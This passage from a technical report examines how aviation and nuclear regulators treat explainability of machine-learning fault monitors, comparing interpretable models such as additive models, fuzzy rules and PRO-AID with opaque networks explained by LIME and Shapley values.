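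An example of a Level 1B system is an airline's ground computer that reads each engine's sensor data after landing. A neural network estimates how many flights remain before the engine needs repair, and an engineer uses the estimate to decide which engines to inspect.

The airline could keep all its scheduled inspections and use the estimates only to bring some of them forward. As of September 2026, EASA's position is that a tool might not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Opening only the engines that the network flags would not be full verification, because an engine with an estimated 100 flights remaining would not be flagged and nobody would check that estimate. The scheduled inspections would check those engines too, provided they were frequent enough to catch a fault without the network.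 An explanation of the estimate would still help the engineer decide where to look first, but a false one would mostly waste time.

If the airline dropped the scheduled inspections and opened an engine only when the network estimated that it had fewer than 40 flights left, it would be relying on the network for safety. EASA would then want the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. Networks of this kind have had typical errors of roughly 13 to 23 flights on simulated engines, so the 40-flight limit would need careful justification.

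The explainability objectives would now matter much more:

- Under EXP-04, the tool should show a range, such as 35 to 85 flights, instead of a bare estimate of 60.
- Under EXP-05, it should give a warning if the airline moves an aircraft to routes much hotter than those in the training data. Sand on those routes could also wear the engine, and a check of the sensor ranges might miss that.
- Under EXP-12, it should show what lowered the estimate, such as a rising exhaust temperature, so that the engineer can compare the engine with its twin on the other wing.
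- Under EXP-17, the developers should confirm that the exhaust temperature really did lower the estimate.
- Under EXP-09, the airline should be able to retrieve the readings and the estimate after an engine failure. It would be wise to keep the version of the network as well.

Even all of this might not be enough for a tool that replaced the only inspection for cracks in a turbine disc. A disc that bursts can destroy an aircraft, so the tool would probably fall under Level A or B, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning. The airline could keep an independent inspection of the disc and rely on the network to detect less dangerous wear.

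### From guidance to proposed rules

Issue 2 is guidance, but EASA can apply it to an individual project by writing it into the conditions for certification. EASA is also turning it into rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this work, names Issue 2 as the basis. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025.

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's first proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will connect those standards to the existing rules for aircraft design, maintenance and air traffic control. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses.

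In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal keeps the initial limit on criticality and bars safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. EASA also calls explanations for operators a key element, because operators need to understand a system's limits and intervene when necessary.

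The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the same article. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety systems and maintenance if people cannot understand or trace how they process inputs and reach decisions, and it wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on an aircraft. If that meant applying DO-178C unchanged, it would exclude almost any trained network. EASA accepts that some opacity will remain and tries to limit the harm it can cause. The pilots have a point that a system should not be treated more leniently because it is called AI, but learning assurance provides a different kind of evidence, and whether it is weaker depends on how well it predicts behaviour in service.

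### Proposed Issue 3 and language models

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from explicit rules and facts). It is draft guidance, so it has less standing than Issue 2.

It also covers language models. Issue 2 covered only machine learning, and it excluded language models because EASA had classed them as hybrid AI, a separate category that combines learning with symbolic methods, even though they are trained neural networks. Waller's slides for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still listed them as hybrid AI.

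*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that these chapters allow off-the-shelf models, such as language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. This is a significant concession because learning assurance depends largely on checking the training data, which an airline cannot do for a language model bought from a supplier. The evaluation would have to make up for that missing check, so it makes sense to keep the limit on criticality low.

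According to the same post, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a proxy for traceability. A reviewer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least confirm that it occurred under conditions the developers had tested. This check is useful, but it would not have exposed the pump network's reliance on river temperature, because July and January were both normal operating conditions.

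The draft would also let EASA lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. A monitor that finds cracks human inspectors often miss might qualify. Developers could collect some of the evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system processes real data but nobody acts on its output.

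For Level 3 systems, EASA suggests that an independent oversight system could replace the human supervisor. Reviewers would then have to understand that system as well.

### The American position and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published less detail than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods and has no comparable list of explainability objectives. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to work within its existing safety requirements. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because assurance has to continue as a model changes. For now, a company seeking approval for a neural network has to agree with the FAA, case by case, on what evidence to provide.

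Both authorities hope to use an industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would describe how to develop machine learning for aeronautical products. The organizations' joint group published a statement of concerns about AI in 2021. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety systems, reported in June that the group planned to publish the standard at the end of 2026. EASA intends to draw on the group's work when it completes its list of acceptable methods, so some gaps in Issue 2 may remain until the standard is published.

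### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI across the economy. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances that could make it unsafe. A supplier could therefore comply without fully explaining the network's internal calculation.

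Article 13 does not apply directly to certified aircraft systems. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. So the explanation a pilot or mechanic receives will depend on the final aviation rules.

The Act itself may apply to European nuclear plants. It classifies AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and its introductory text gives monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. A model that protected a plant's cooling system could therefore qualify, although one that only scheduled routine maintenance probably would not.

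The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as critical infrastructure and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not relax EASA's existing safety requirements.

### Spacecraft

Space agencies act more as customers than regulators and write their requirements into projects and contracts. NASA's software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2D, require developers to trace software requirements to the design, code and tests. For safety-critical software, they also require the strict form of test coverage that DO-178C reserves for Level A. A neural network on a spacecraft would pose the same difficulty as one on an aircraft.

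The European Space Agency uses standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which issued a handbook on machine learning in 2024. The handbook is advisory and binds a supplier only if a contract requires it. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) offers further advice from a European research project, for AI on board spacecraft and on the ground. Neither agency has a general rule that a monitoring model must explain its individual alarms. The mission team largely decides how much explanation to ask for from a satellite monitor that only advises ground controllers.

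## The view that the model itself should be simple enough to follow

Regulators have trouble with trained networks largely because nobody can trace a requirement through them. Engineers could trace requirements through a model that is interpretable by construction, see which readings it uses, and work out in advance how it would respond to a fault. People who favour such models also argue that they are usually about as accurate as opaque ones, though this is their most disputed claim.

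### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision and then try to explain it. The usual explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. An imperfect imitation is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which ones.

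An imitation can also match the original model's outputs for different reasons. In the pump example, a rule that used only vibration might have matched the network's alarms all summer, even though the network relied on the river's temperature. And if the monitor fails, engineers have two models to troubleshoot.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. More inputs also mean more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the factors, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. A pump monitor that reads 53 sensors is likewise exposed to more sensor faults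 than one that reads five.

Rudin limits the claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as the temperature at a named point in a pipe. Most plant readings qualify, but camera images and raw vibration waveforms do not. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

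There is also a theoretical argument for simple models. Many different models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple, accurate model, but this is not guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time.

### A prediction as a visible sum

An additive model produces its answer as a sum that a person can check. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives the formula for one type, the explainable boosting machine:

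score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each z is a reading. Each fᵢ is a curve that converts one reading into points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of readings, such as high vibration at low speed. Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, and an engineer can plot every curve before the model enters service.

Suppose a model of this kind had learned from the same summer failures as the pump network, and that it raises an alarm when the score is above zero. With invented numbers, its calculation might look like this:

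| Term | July | January |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Vibration at 5 mm per second | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| River at 22 °C in July, 6 °C in January | +2.9 | −0.6 |
| Motor current | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Score | +0.5 | −3.0 |

The July column is a faithful explanation because the model computes its answer by adding up exactly these points. An opaque model needs a separate method, such as Shapley values, to estimate comparable figures. An engineer who saw that river temperature contributed seven times as much as vibration would probably ask why, and could raise the question before any alarm by looking at the temperature curve.

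The wind-farm paper recommends training the full model first and then having an expert remove terms that make no physical sense. Removing them can reduce accuracy. In the pump example, removing the river term might well make the model less accurate on the old records but more accurate in January.

Seeing how a model adds up its score can mislead someone who takes the sum as an explanation of how the pump works. If two readings always rise together, training can divide the points between them in many ways that fit the data equally well, so a reading that contributes little to the score may still matter.

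### Rules for a jet engine

Rules are another way to build a readable model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many flights a simulated jet engine has left from the average of 13 sensor readings during cruise. Under a typical rule, if temperature T30 is high, pressure P15 is low and pressure P40 is medium, the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor has changed by −0.00186, where zero means healthy.

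"High" is a matter of degree in these rules. A temperature can count as 70 percent medium and 30 percent high, and the rules for both categories contribute in those proportions. If the medium rule gives −0.002 and the high rule gives −0.006, the result is −0.0032.

The model works from sensor readings to the health of each component, then to damage on each of the engine's two shafts, and finally to the engine's remaining life. Henry and colleagues train the health rules first and freeze them. Otherwise, training the whole model to predict remaining life could turn "compressor health" into an estimate of remaining life that had little to do with the compressor.

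### How PRO-AID diagnoses a fault from physics

Argonne's PRO-AID, the tool in the mock application that Sandia reviewed, uses physical laws instead of rules learned from data. In *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues apply it to the equipment that heats water on its way to a nuclear plant's steam generators.

PRO-AID first needs equations for healthy equipment. The flow into a closed section of pipe must equal the flow out of it, and the energy must balance too. Other equations contain coefficients that engineers fit to the plant's own data. For the pressure lost across a section, the difference between measurement and model is:

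residual = P_in − P_out − (θ₀ + θ₁w + θ₂w²)

Here P_in and P_out are the measured pressures, w is the flow, and the three θ values are the fitted coefficients. The residual should stay close to zero while the section and its sensors are working properly. PRO-AID treats a residual as a symptom when a statistical test indicates that it is too far from zero to be noise.

Older plants often lack some of the sensors that the equations need. The heaters closest to the steam generators had no flow meters of their own, so the team calculated each heater's flow from balance equations and other readings. They call such a value a virtual sensor. PRO-AID records which real sensors and components each virtual sensor depends on, because a fault in any of them could make its value wrong.

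Each fault should disturb some residuals and leave others at zero. The team lists this pattern for 19 faults in two heaters and their sensors, using six residuals. Only seven of the faults have a unique pattern. Fouling (a build-up of deposits) in one heater, for instance, has the same pattern as a fault in a pressure sensor.

In real data from shortly after a plant startup, four residuals moved away from zero. Either fouling in both heaters or a fault in the total flow meter could explain this. The team favoured fouling because the meter's error would have had to appear within 17 days and then stop growing. The plant's operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but did not confirm the exact cause. This is one event, but it happened in a working plant, and the team did not know about the problem in advance.

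### Ranking two faults with Bayes' rule

When several faults fit, PRO-AID can rank them by probability. It starts with the prior probability of each fault and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(fault given symptom) = P(fault) × P(symptom given fault) / P(symptom)

Suppose engineers know that a heater has either fouled tubes or a faulty inlet thermometer, but not both. From experience, they put the probability of fouling at 80 percent. They then notice that the inlet thermometer disagrees with the one on the parallel heater, although both measure water from the same pipe. A faulty thermometer would cause this disagreement 90 percent of the time. If the tubes are fouled, only noise could cause it, say 5 percent of the time.

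| Fault | Prior | Chance of the symptom | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouled tubes | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 18% |
| Faulty thermometer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 82% |

The products add up to 0.22, which is P(symptom). Dividing each product by 0.22 gives the last column. The symptom has reversed the ranking, so the engineers should check the thermometer before opening the heater.

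They can also dispute any number in the table. If thermometers of this type rarely fail and the prior is 2 percent instead of 20, the probability of a faulty thermometer is only 27 percent. If the priors stay the same but noise makes the thermometers disagree 30 percent of the time, the probability is 43 percent. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) warns that this family of methods is highly sensitive to false alarms. A reviewer would therefore want evidence for the priors and the noise, but would at least know where to look for it.

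### A language model that explains the diagnosis

A table of residuals is not much help to an operator in a hurry. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to put PRO-AID's diagnoses into words. A conventional program called the symbolic engine stores the links between residuals, faults and sensors, and passes the relevant ones to the language model. Argonne said in an announcement carried by Business Wire that this arrangement "acts to eliminate hallucinations", which are false statements that a language model presents as fact.

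The team tested it on Argonne's liquid sodium loop. Staff added 10 °C to the readings of temperature sensor TC 117. About a minute later, five residuals had moved away from zero, and PRO-AID correctly identified the sensor. The language model reported this diagnosis correctly, but its answers to further questions were less reliable.

When the team asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, the language model listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9. F6 was the diagnosis, but F5 was also missing from the list, so an operator could not tell whether PRO-AID had ruled it out. The language model explained that the other faults did not match F6's pattern, which is true but nearly circular. A better answer would have named the residual that stayed at zero. The sensor lists suggest this was r4, presumably the only version of the heat-transfer check that did not use TC 117.

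The team also asked about TC 119, a healthy sensor. The language model wrote that the sensor's readings were becoming less consistent, then concluded that it was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct. Its conclusion was correct, but the evidence it gave points to a fault. The language model was also interpreting sensor statistics itself instead of reporting PRO-AID's reasoning, so PRO-AID's sound diagnosis did little to prevent the error.

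The language model could also make mistakes that did not occur in this test, such as turning an 82 percent probability into a flat statement that the thermometer has failed. Better language models should make fewer such errors, and engineers could catch many of the rest with a short program that compares every explanation with the faults, residuals and probabilities PRO-AID stores. A large neural network has no equivalent record of its reasoning.

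### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, argues, contrary to Rudin, that simple models often have modest accuracy on complex tasks and that accuracy generally falls as models become easier to explain. Recent tests on monitoring data partly support both sides.

*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated chemical plant. Its simple detector is a set of linear regressions, each predicting one reading from all the others. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the European Space Agency's satellite benchmark. Its readable method, ECOD, gives each channel (one stream of measurements) more points the rarer its current value is, then adds up the points. The table compares these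 models and the jet-engine rules with neural networks.

| Data and measure | Simpler model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant: average accuracy in detecting 17 faults | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| Jet engines: typical error in remaining life | 11.5 flights | 8.2 flights |
| Satellite, six channels: detection score | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Satellite, all channels: detection score | 0.07 | 0.78 |

The satellite score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises false alarms more than missed anomalies.

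In the chemical plant, the regressions' whole lead over the network came from four faults. On one of them, the regressions were 99.7 percent accurate and the network 28.6 percent. Fixed limits on each sensor reached 41 percent on the same fault, so the network was probably a poor example of its kind. The regressions and the network did about equally well on the other 13 faults.

A neural network identified which fault had occurred with 99 percent accuracy, compared with 93 and 91 percent for two methods that combine many decision trees. But a person cannot easily follow hundreds of trees either, so this test did not include a readable model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines as comparable in accuracy to such combinations of trees, so a readable model of this kind might have come close to 93 percent.

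With all the satellite's channels, only about one in 13 of ECOD's alarms was real, compared with five in six for the best network. ECOD scores each channel separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of readings that each look normal. The network had also learned from labelled anomalies, which ECOD had not, so the difference in simplicity does not explain the whole gap.

A readable detector can account for relations between channels. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) predict each reading as a weighted sum of recent readings from all channels and raise an alarm if the error is large. They report that this method matches or beats the best deep detectors on a wide range of tests, including some on NASA spacecraft data. For the NRC staff's seven pump readings and a 15-second window, the method would need 742 coefficients, compared with the autoencoder's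 251,783 parameters.

They also explain why it works. If normal readings vary randomly around a pattern that does not change over time (a stationary Gaussian process), the best prediction from a fixed window of readings is a weighted sum of those readings, and a neural network can't improve on it. A plant that changes power or switches pumps fits that description less well. The researchers call for harder tests that could show where deep models help.

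For the jet engines, the network's lead of about three flights is only a rough figure because the studies used different features and different limits on remaining life. Henry and colleagues ran a cleaner test within their own model, replacing the fixed rules for component damage with rules trained to predict remaining life and comparing both versions on the same engines. The fixed rules kept the damage values meaningful but made predictions less accurate by about 2.1 flights (95 percent interval, 1.1 to 3.3), a modest loss for a more readable model.

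### Faults that the model leaves out

A physics-based diagnosis can be clear and still omit the true cause. Neither the heater example nor the pump classifier allows for a cause that nobody listed, such as a leaking valve. Argonne National Laboratory says that users do not have to supply a list of candidate faults, because PRO-AID assembles its model from a library of components. But the library still limits what PRO-AID can diagnose. A fault missing from the library may disturb a residual and raise an alarm, and PRO-AID could then attribute the fault to the wrong part.

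Some equipment also has too few sensors to be modeled. In the feedwater system, the Argonne team could not build models for two of the four heaters or for any of the three main feed pumps. For three smaller pumps, they could detect a fault but not tell whether it was in the pump or in a sensor.

The best reply is that engineers know about these gaps before the monitor enters service. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors and found none that could reliably identify a fault in the engine's fan. As this would suggest, when they left engines with only a fan fault out of the training data, the model did worst on those engines, with an error of 19.6 flights. Its estimates were also too optimistic, which is more dangerous than being too pessimistic. They argue that the failure is visible because the damage value stops rising partway. But a mechanic could easily take a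 low damage value to mean that the engine is healthy, so the main protection is the search of sensor combinations, provided someone responds to it by adding a sensor or an inspection.

### The cost of physics and the number of rules

Physics models have traditionally needed months of expert work. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues fit the coefficients to plant data because, they note, asking specialists for each component's design details would defeat the purpose of cutting maintenance costs. Argonne now uses generative AI to convert a plant's piping diagram into PRO-AID's input. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) similarly uses language models to build diagnostic models from written documents, and takes a nuclear system as its example. The AI might overlook a valve, but an engineer can check the result against the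 drawing once, before anyone relies on it.

Argonne also says that PRO-AID recalibrates itself during operation. This saves work but weakens the case for a model that people can review in advance. If a pump wears slowly, recalibration could treat the wear as normal behaviour and keep the residual near zero.

A model made of simple parts can also be too large to follow. The chemical plant has 53 variables, so predicting each one from all the others takes 2,809 coefficients. An additive model of the jet engine's 13 readings could have a curve for each reading and a term for each of the 78 pairs of readings. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, but the engine model has 411 rules.

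But nobody has to read all 411 rules to understand one prediction. Each component-health estimate uses three sensors and 27 rules, of which at most eight apply at any moment. A licensing reviewer would have to read them all, which would take about seven hours at a minute per rule. Developers can also make training favour small models. Rudin describes a method that minimises this quantity:

error rate + λ × number of rules

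With λ set to 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. By choosing λ, the developer states openly how much accuracy they will give up for a simpler model.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

None of these tests compared the two kinds of model fairly on data from a working plant. A better test would give two teams the same sensor records, labelled faults and time, and ask one for the best readable model and the other for the best model of any kind. Both teams should be free to clean the data and choose new features, because Rudin expects readable models to gain most of their advantage at that stage.

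The organisers would then test both models on later data that neither team had seen, including types of fault absent from the training records. They would set both models to the same rate of false alarms and compare how many faults each one missed and how early it found the rest. They should also check that people can follow the readable model, by asking plant engineers to predict its output for new readings. They would need to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. A difference of two flights may be unimportant if the airline keeps its scheduled inspections, but it would matter if the estimate replaced them.

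An opaque model would be hard to justify if a readable one performed nearly as well at the same work on several plants and engines. But if the readable model missed many more faults, an operator who insisted on it would be accepting a real risk in order to have a model that people can understand.

Rudin suggests gathering such evidence more easily by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For the NRC staff's pump monitor, a first step could be to run the 742-coefficient regression on the same 27 simulated faults.

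## The view that an opaque model can be explained from outside

In 2023 Idaho National Laboratory did what Rudin suggests and tested readable models beside opaque ones. It trained six kinds of model on records from the pumps that push river water through the condensers of working American nuclear plants. The models had to recognise when grass and debris were clogging the waterbox, the chamber where the water enters the condenser. The table gives the median share of these fouling records that each kind of model detected on pumps left out of its training.

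| Model | Trained on equal numbers of healthy and fouled records | Trained on five healthy records per fouled one |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97% | 82% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 97% | 80% |
| Simple Bayesian model | 94% | 63% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81% | 48% |
| Linear classifier | 88% | 37% |
| Single decision tree | 98% | 0% |

Pumps are healthy most of the time, so the right-hand column is closer to the records an engineer starts with. But developers can discard surplus healthy records before training, and then a single tree does as well as the neural network. The measure also leaves out false alarms. This is fairly weak evidence for opaque models, though it suggests they perform better on untidy data.

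Supporters of explanation from outside would keep the neural network and attach an attribution method, a separate program that estimates how much each reading contributed to each alarm. Because the program only has to run the model on altered readings and record the outputs, it works even when the supplier keeps the model's parameters secret. It also works on camera images and vibration waveforms, for which Rudin does not claim that readable models are as accurate.

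### LIME: a small imitation near one alarm

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of the readings that set off the alarm. The program makes up many sets of readings, runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. Sets close to the real readings count for more:

weight = e^(−distance² / σ²)

The developer chooses σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. LIME also penalises complicated imitations, so the result stays short enough to read.

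Rudin's objection to imitations also applies to LIME, but less strongly, because LIME only has to match the model near one case. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (2022) warns that even this may fail if the model's output changes very irregularly near that case.

### Shapley values and the two pressure sensors

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the readings, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for this alarm and its average score. The credit for reading i is:

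φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of readings, and the sum runs over every set S of readings that leaves out reading i. |S| is the number of readings in the set, and v(S) is the expected score when only those readings are known. The last bracket is the change in the expected score when reading i is also known. The fraction makes φᵢ the average change over all the orders in which someone could learn the readings one by one. The credits always add up to the payoff.

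Seven readings form 128 sets, but 53 form about nine quadrillion, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) usually estimate the credits.

A model cannot run with readings missing, so calculating v(S) requires filling the gaps, and the formula does not specify how. The marginal version fills them with values from any past records, while the conditional version uses only past records that match the known readings.

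Suppose two pressure sensors, A and B, have always agreed, and both now read 4 units above normal. The model's score equals the rise in sensor A and does not depend on sensor B.

| Readings known | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4 | 4 |
| B only | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |

The two versions differ in one row. If only B is known, the marginal version fills in A with an ordinary past value, which averages zero. The conditional version fills in A with 4, because A has always matched B. With two readings there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

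- Marginal credit for A: ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 0) = 4
- Marginal credit for B: ½(0 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 0
- Conditional credit for A: ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2
- Conditional credit for B: ½(4 − 0) + ½(4 − 4) = 2

A technician who sees 4 for sensor A and 0 for sensor B learns that the alarm depends entirely on A. The technician would be wise to check A's calibration, since a fault there could cause a false alarm or hide a real rise in pressure. But the technician might think B's zero means that B reads normal, and waste an hour looking for a nonexistent disagreement between the sensors.

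Credits of 2 and 2 show that both sensors' readings contain evidence of high pressure. Two sensors are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone, so the technician would probably inspect the pump. But the technician might also wrongly conclude that the model cross-checks its sensors, when a fault in A alone could make its output wrong.

If A drifts up by 4 while B stays normal, the marginal credits are still 4 and 0. The conditional credits change from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0, because B's reading no longer predicts a high score. In this example, only the conditional version distinguishes high pressure from a bad sensor, although a technician could do the same by looking at gauge B.

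Specialists have disagreed for years about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every use because the conditional one confuses association with cause. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of readings that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. For a monitoring system, this suggests using marginal credits to find faults in the model and conditional credits to learn about the equipment. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that marginal credits are much easier to calculate, so a developer may choose them for that reason even when conditional credits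 would suit the purpose better.

### Accident classification and engine life

In *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) trained several models to classify reactor accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was accurate and quick to run. Najar and Wang used attribution to explain its mistakes and checked those explanations against engineering principles.

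*Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes such a check in more detail. They gave a neural network ten readings from each of 44,639 records of simulated accidents in which a reactor loses coolant through a broken pipe. The network predicted the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel and classified the break as small, medium or large. It classified 93.9 percent of the test records correctly, but mistook a medium break for a large one 206 times.

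SHAP ranked steam generator pressure as the most important reading for both tasks. Najar and Wang accept this because losing coolant should affect how heat leaves the steam generator. The physics is sound, but it checks the explanation against the reactor rather than the network. The ten readings also include the temperatures of the water leaving and returning to the reactor, and an average coolant temperature. These are closely linked, so the credit each one gets could depend heavily on which version of the Shapley value is used.

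In aviation, *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) applies SHAP to a neural network that predicts remaining engine life on the easiest of NASA's simulated engine data sets. The network's typical error was 8.2 flights. The researchers calculated credits for every test record and used them to cut 18 variables to five, aiming to help where an aircraft has few sensors. They then grouped engine records using either the raw readings or their SHAP values. Selecting sensors this way is a practical use of attribution, but a low credit does not show that a sensor is useless. In the two-sensor example, B gets no credit under the marginal version, but it would be the better sensor to keep if A were unreliable.

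### What attribution found in Idaho's pump data

Idaho's 2022 work used hourly records from the Salem plant in New Jersey. The models took five inputs for each pump: the motor current, the temperatures of the motor's winding and of its inboard and outboard bearings, and the differential temperature, which is how much the river water warms in the condenser. An XGBoost model trained on 13,768 records correctly classified 89.3 percent of 1,566 records from a different pump. A random forest and a neural network, tested on other periods, classified about 84 and 83 percent correctly.

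Both SHAP and LIME ranked differential temperature first, which makes sense because fouling raises it. They also gave weight to the outboard bearing's temperature, which rises and falls with the weather. In one case the random forest diagnosed fouling with 82 percent confidence, and LIME's explanation listed the low bearing temperature as supporting the diagnosis. Fouling is more common at Salem in winter, and Idaho National Laboratory concluded that the model might be using the bearing's temperature as a sign of the season, regardless of the pump's condition.

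This case resembles the invented pump that relied on river temperature, but here an explanation exposed the problem, because the team knew the plant well enough to find the bearing suspicious. Two analysts who tried an early display of the model were also surprised to see bearing temperatures in it, and said that these alone were no use for diagnosing fouling.

Conditional Shapley values could take this investigation further. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that they can give credit to a variable that has no direct effect on the model. Some researchers consider this an advantage because it can reveal that a model is using a stand-in for another variable. Engineers could include air temperature in the calculation even though it is not an input to the model. If air temperature received a large credit, that would support the suspicion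 about the season.

The laboratory has since built these methods into VIPER, a program for maintenance engineers. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a random forest, a neural network and a support vector model vote on the diagnosis. The majority was right in three of four test cases and the most confident model was right in all four, but four cases are too few to choose between the two voting rules.

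Seven people with some experience of maintenance work or its software then tried VIPER. Most used its table of important readings to check the diagnosis, as the designers had intended, and six of them gave its ease of use an average rating of 5.2 out of 7. At an event for plant staff, 17 of 22 comments were that the display contained nothing unnecessary. These ratings and comments are opinions of the display and do not measure whether staff make better decisions with it.

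### When two methods give two answers

SHAP and LIME disagreed at Salem about the second most important reading. The table shows the average size of each reading's credit.

| Reading | SHAP, neural network | SHAP, random forest | LIME, neural network | LIME, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential temperature | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Motor current | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.122 |
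| Outboard bearing temperature | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Inboard bearing temperature | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.031 |
| Winding temperature | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

For the neural network, LIME gives motor current and the outboard bearing nearly equal importance, so its disagreement with SHAP may mean little. For the random forest, LIME rates motor current much more important than the bearing, and SHAP reverses the order. Plant engineers regard motor current as a main symptom of fouling, so someone who saw only LIME's ranking would have less reason to suspect the season.

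Explanations can also differ because the models do. In one of VIPER's test cases, the random forest and the neural network both correctly diagnosed a damaged pump diffuser. LIME ranked the inboard bearing's temperature as the most important reading for the forest. For the network, it ranked differential temperature highest, though that reading counted against the correct diagnosis. Both explanations may be faithful, since two models can use the readings differently and reach the same answer. The bearing temperature is still doubtful evidence, because the training records contained very few diffuser faults and the forest may have learned the conditions on those particular days.

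### When a small change rearranges the credit

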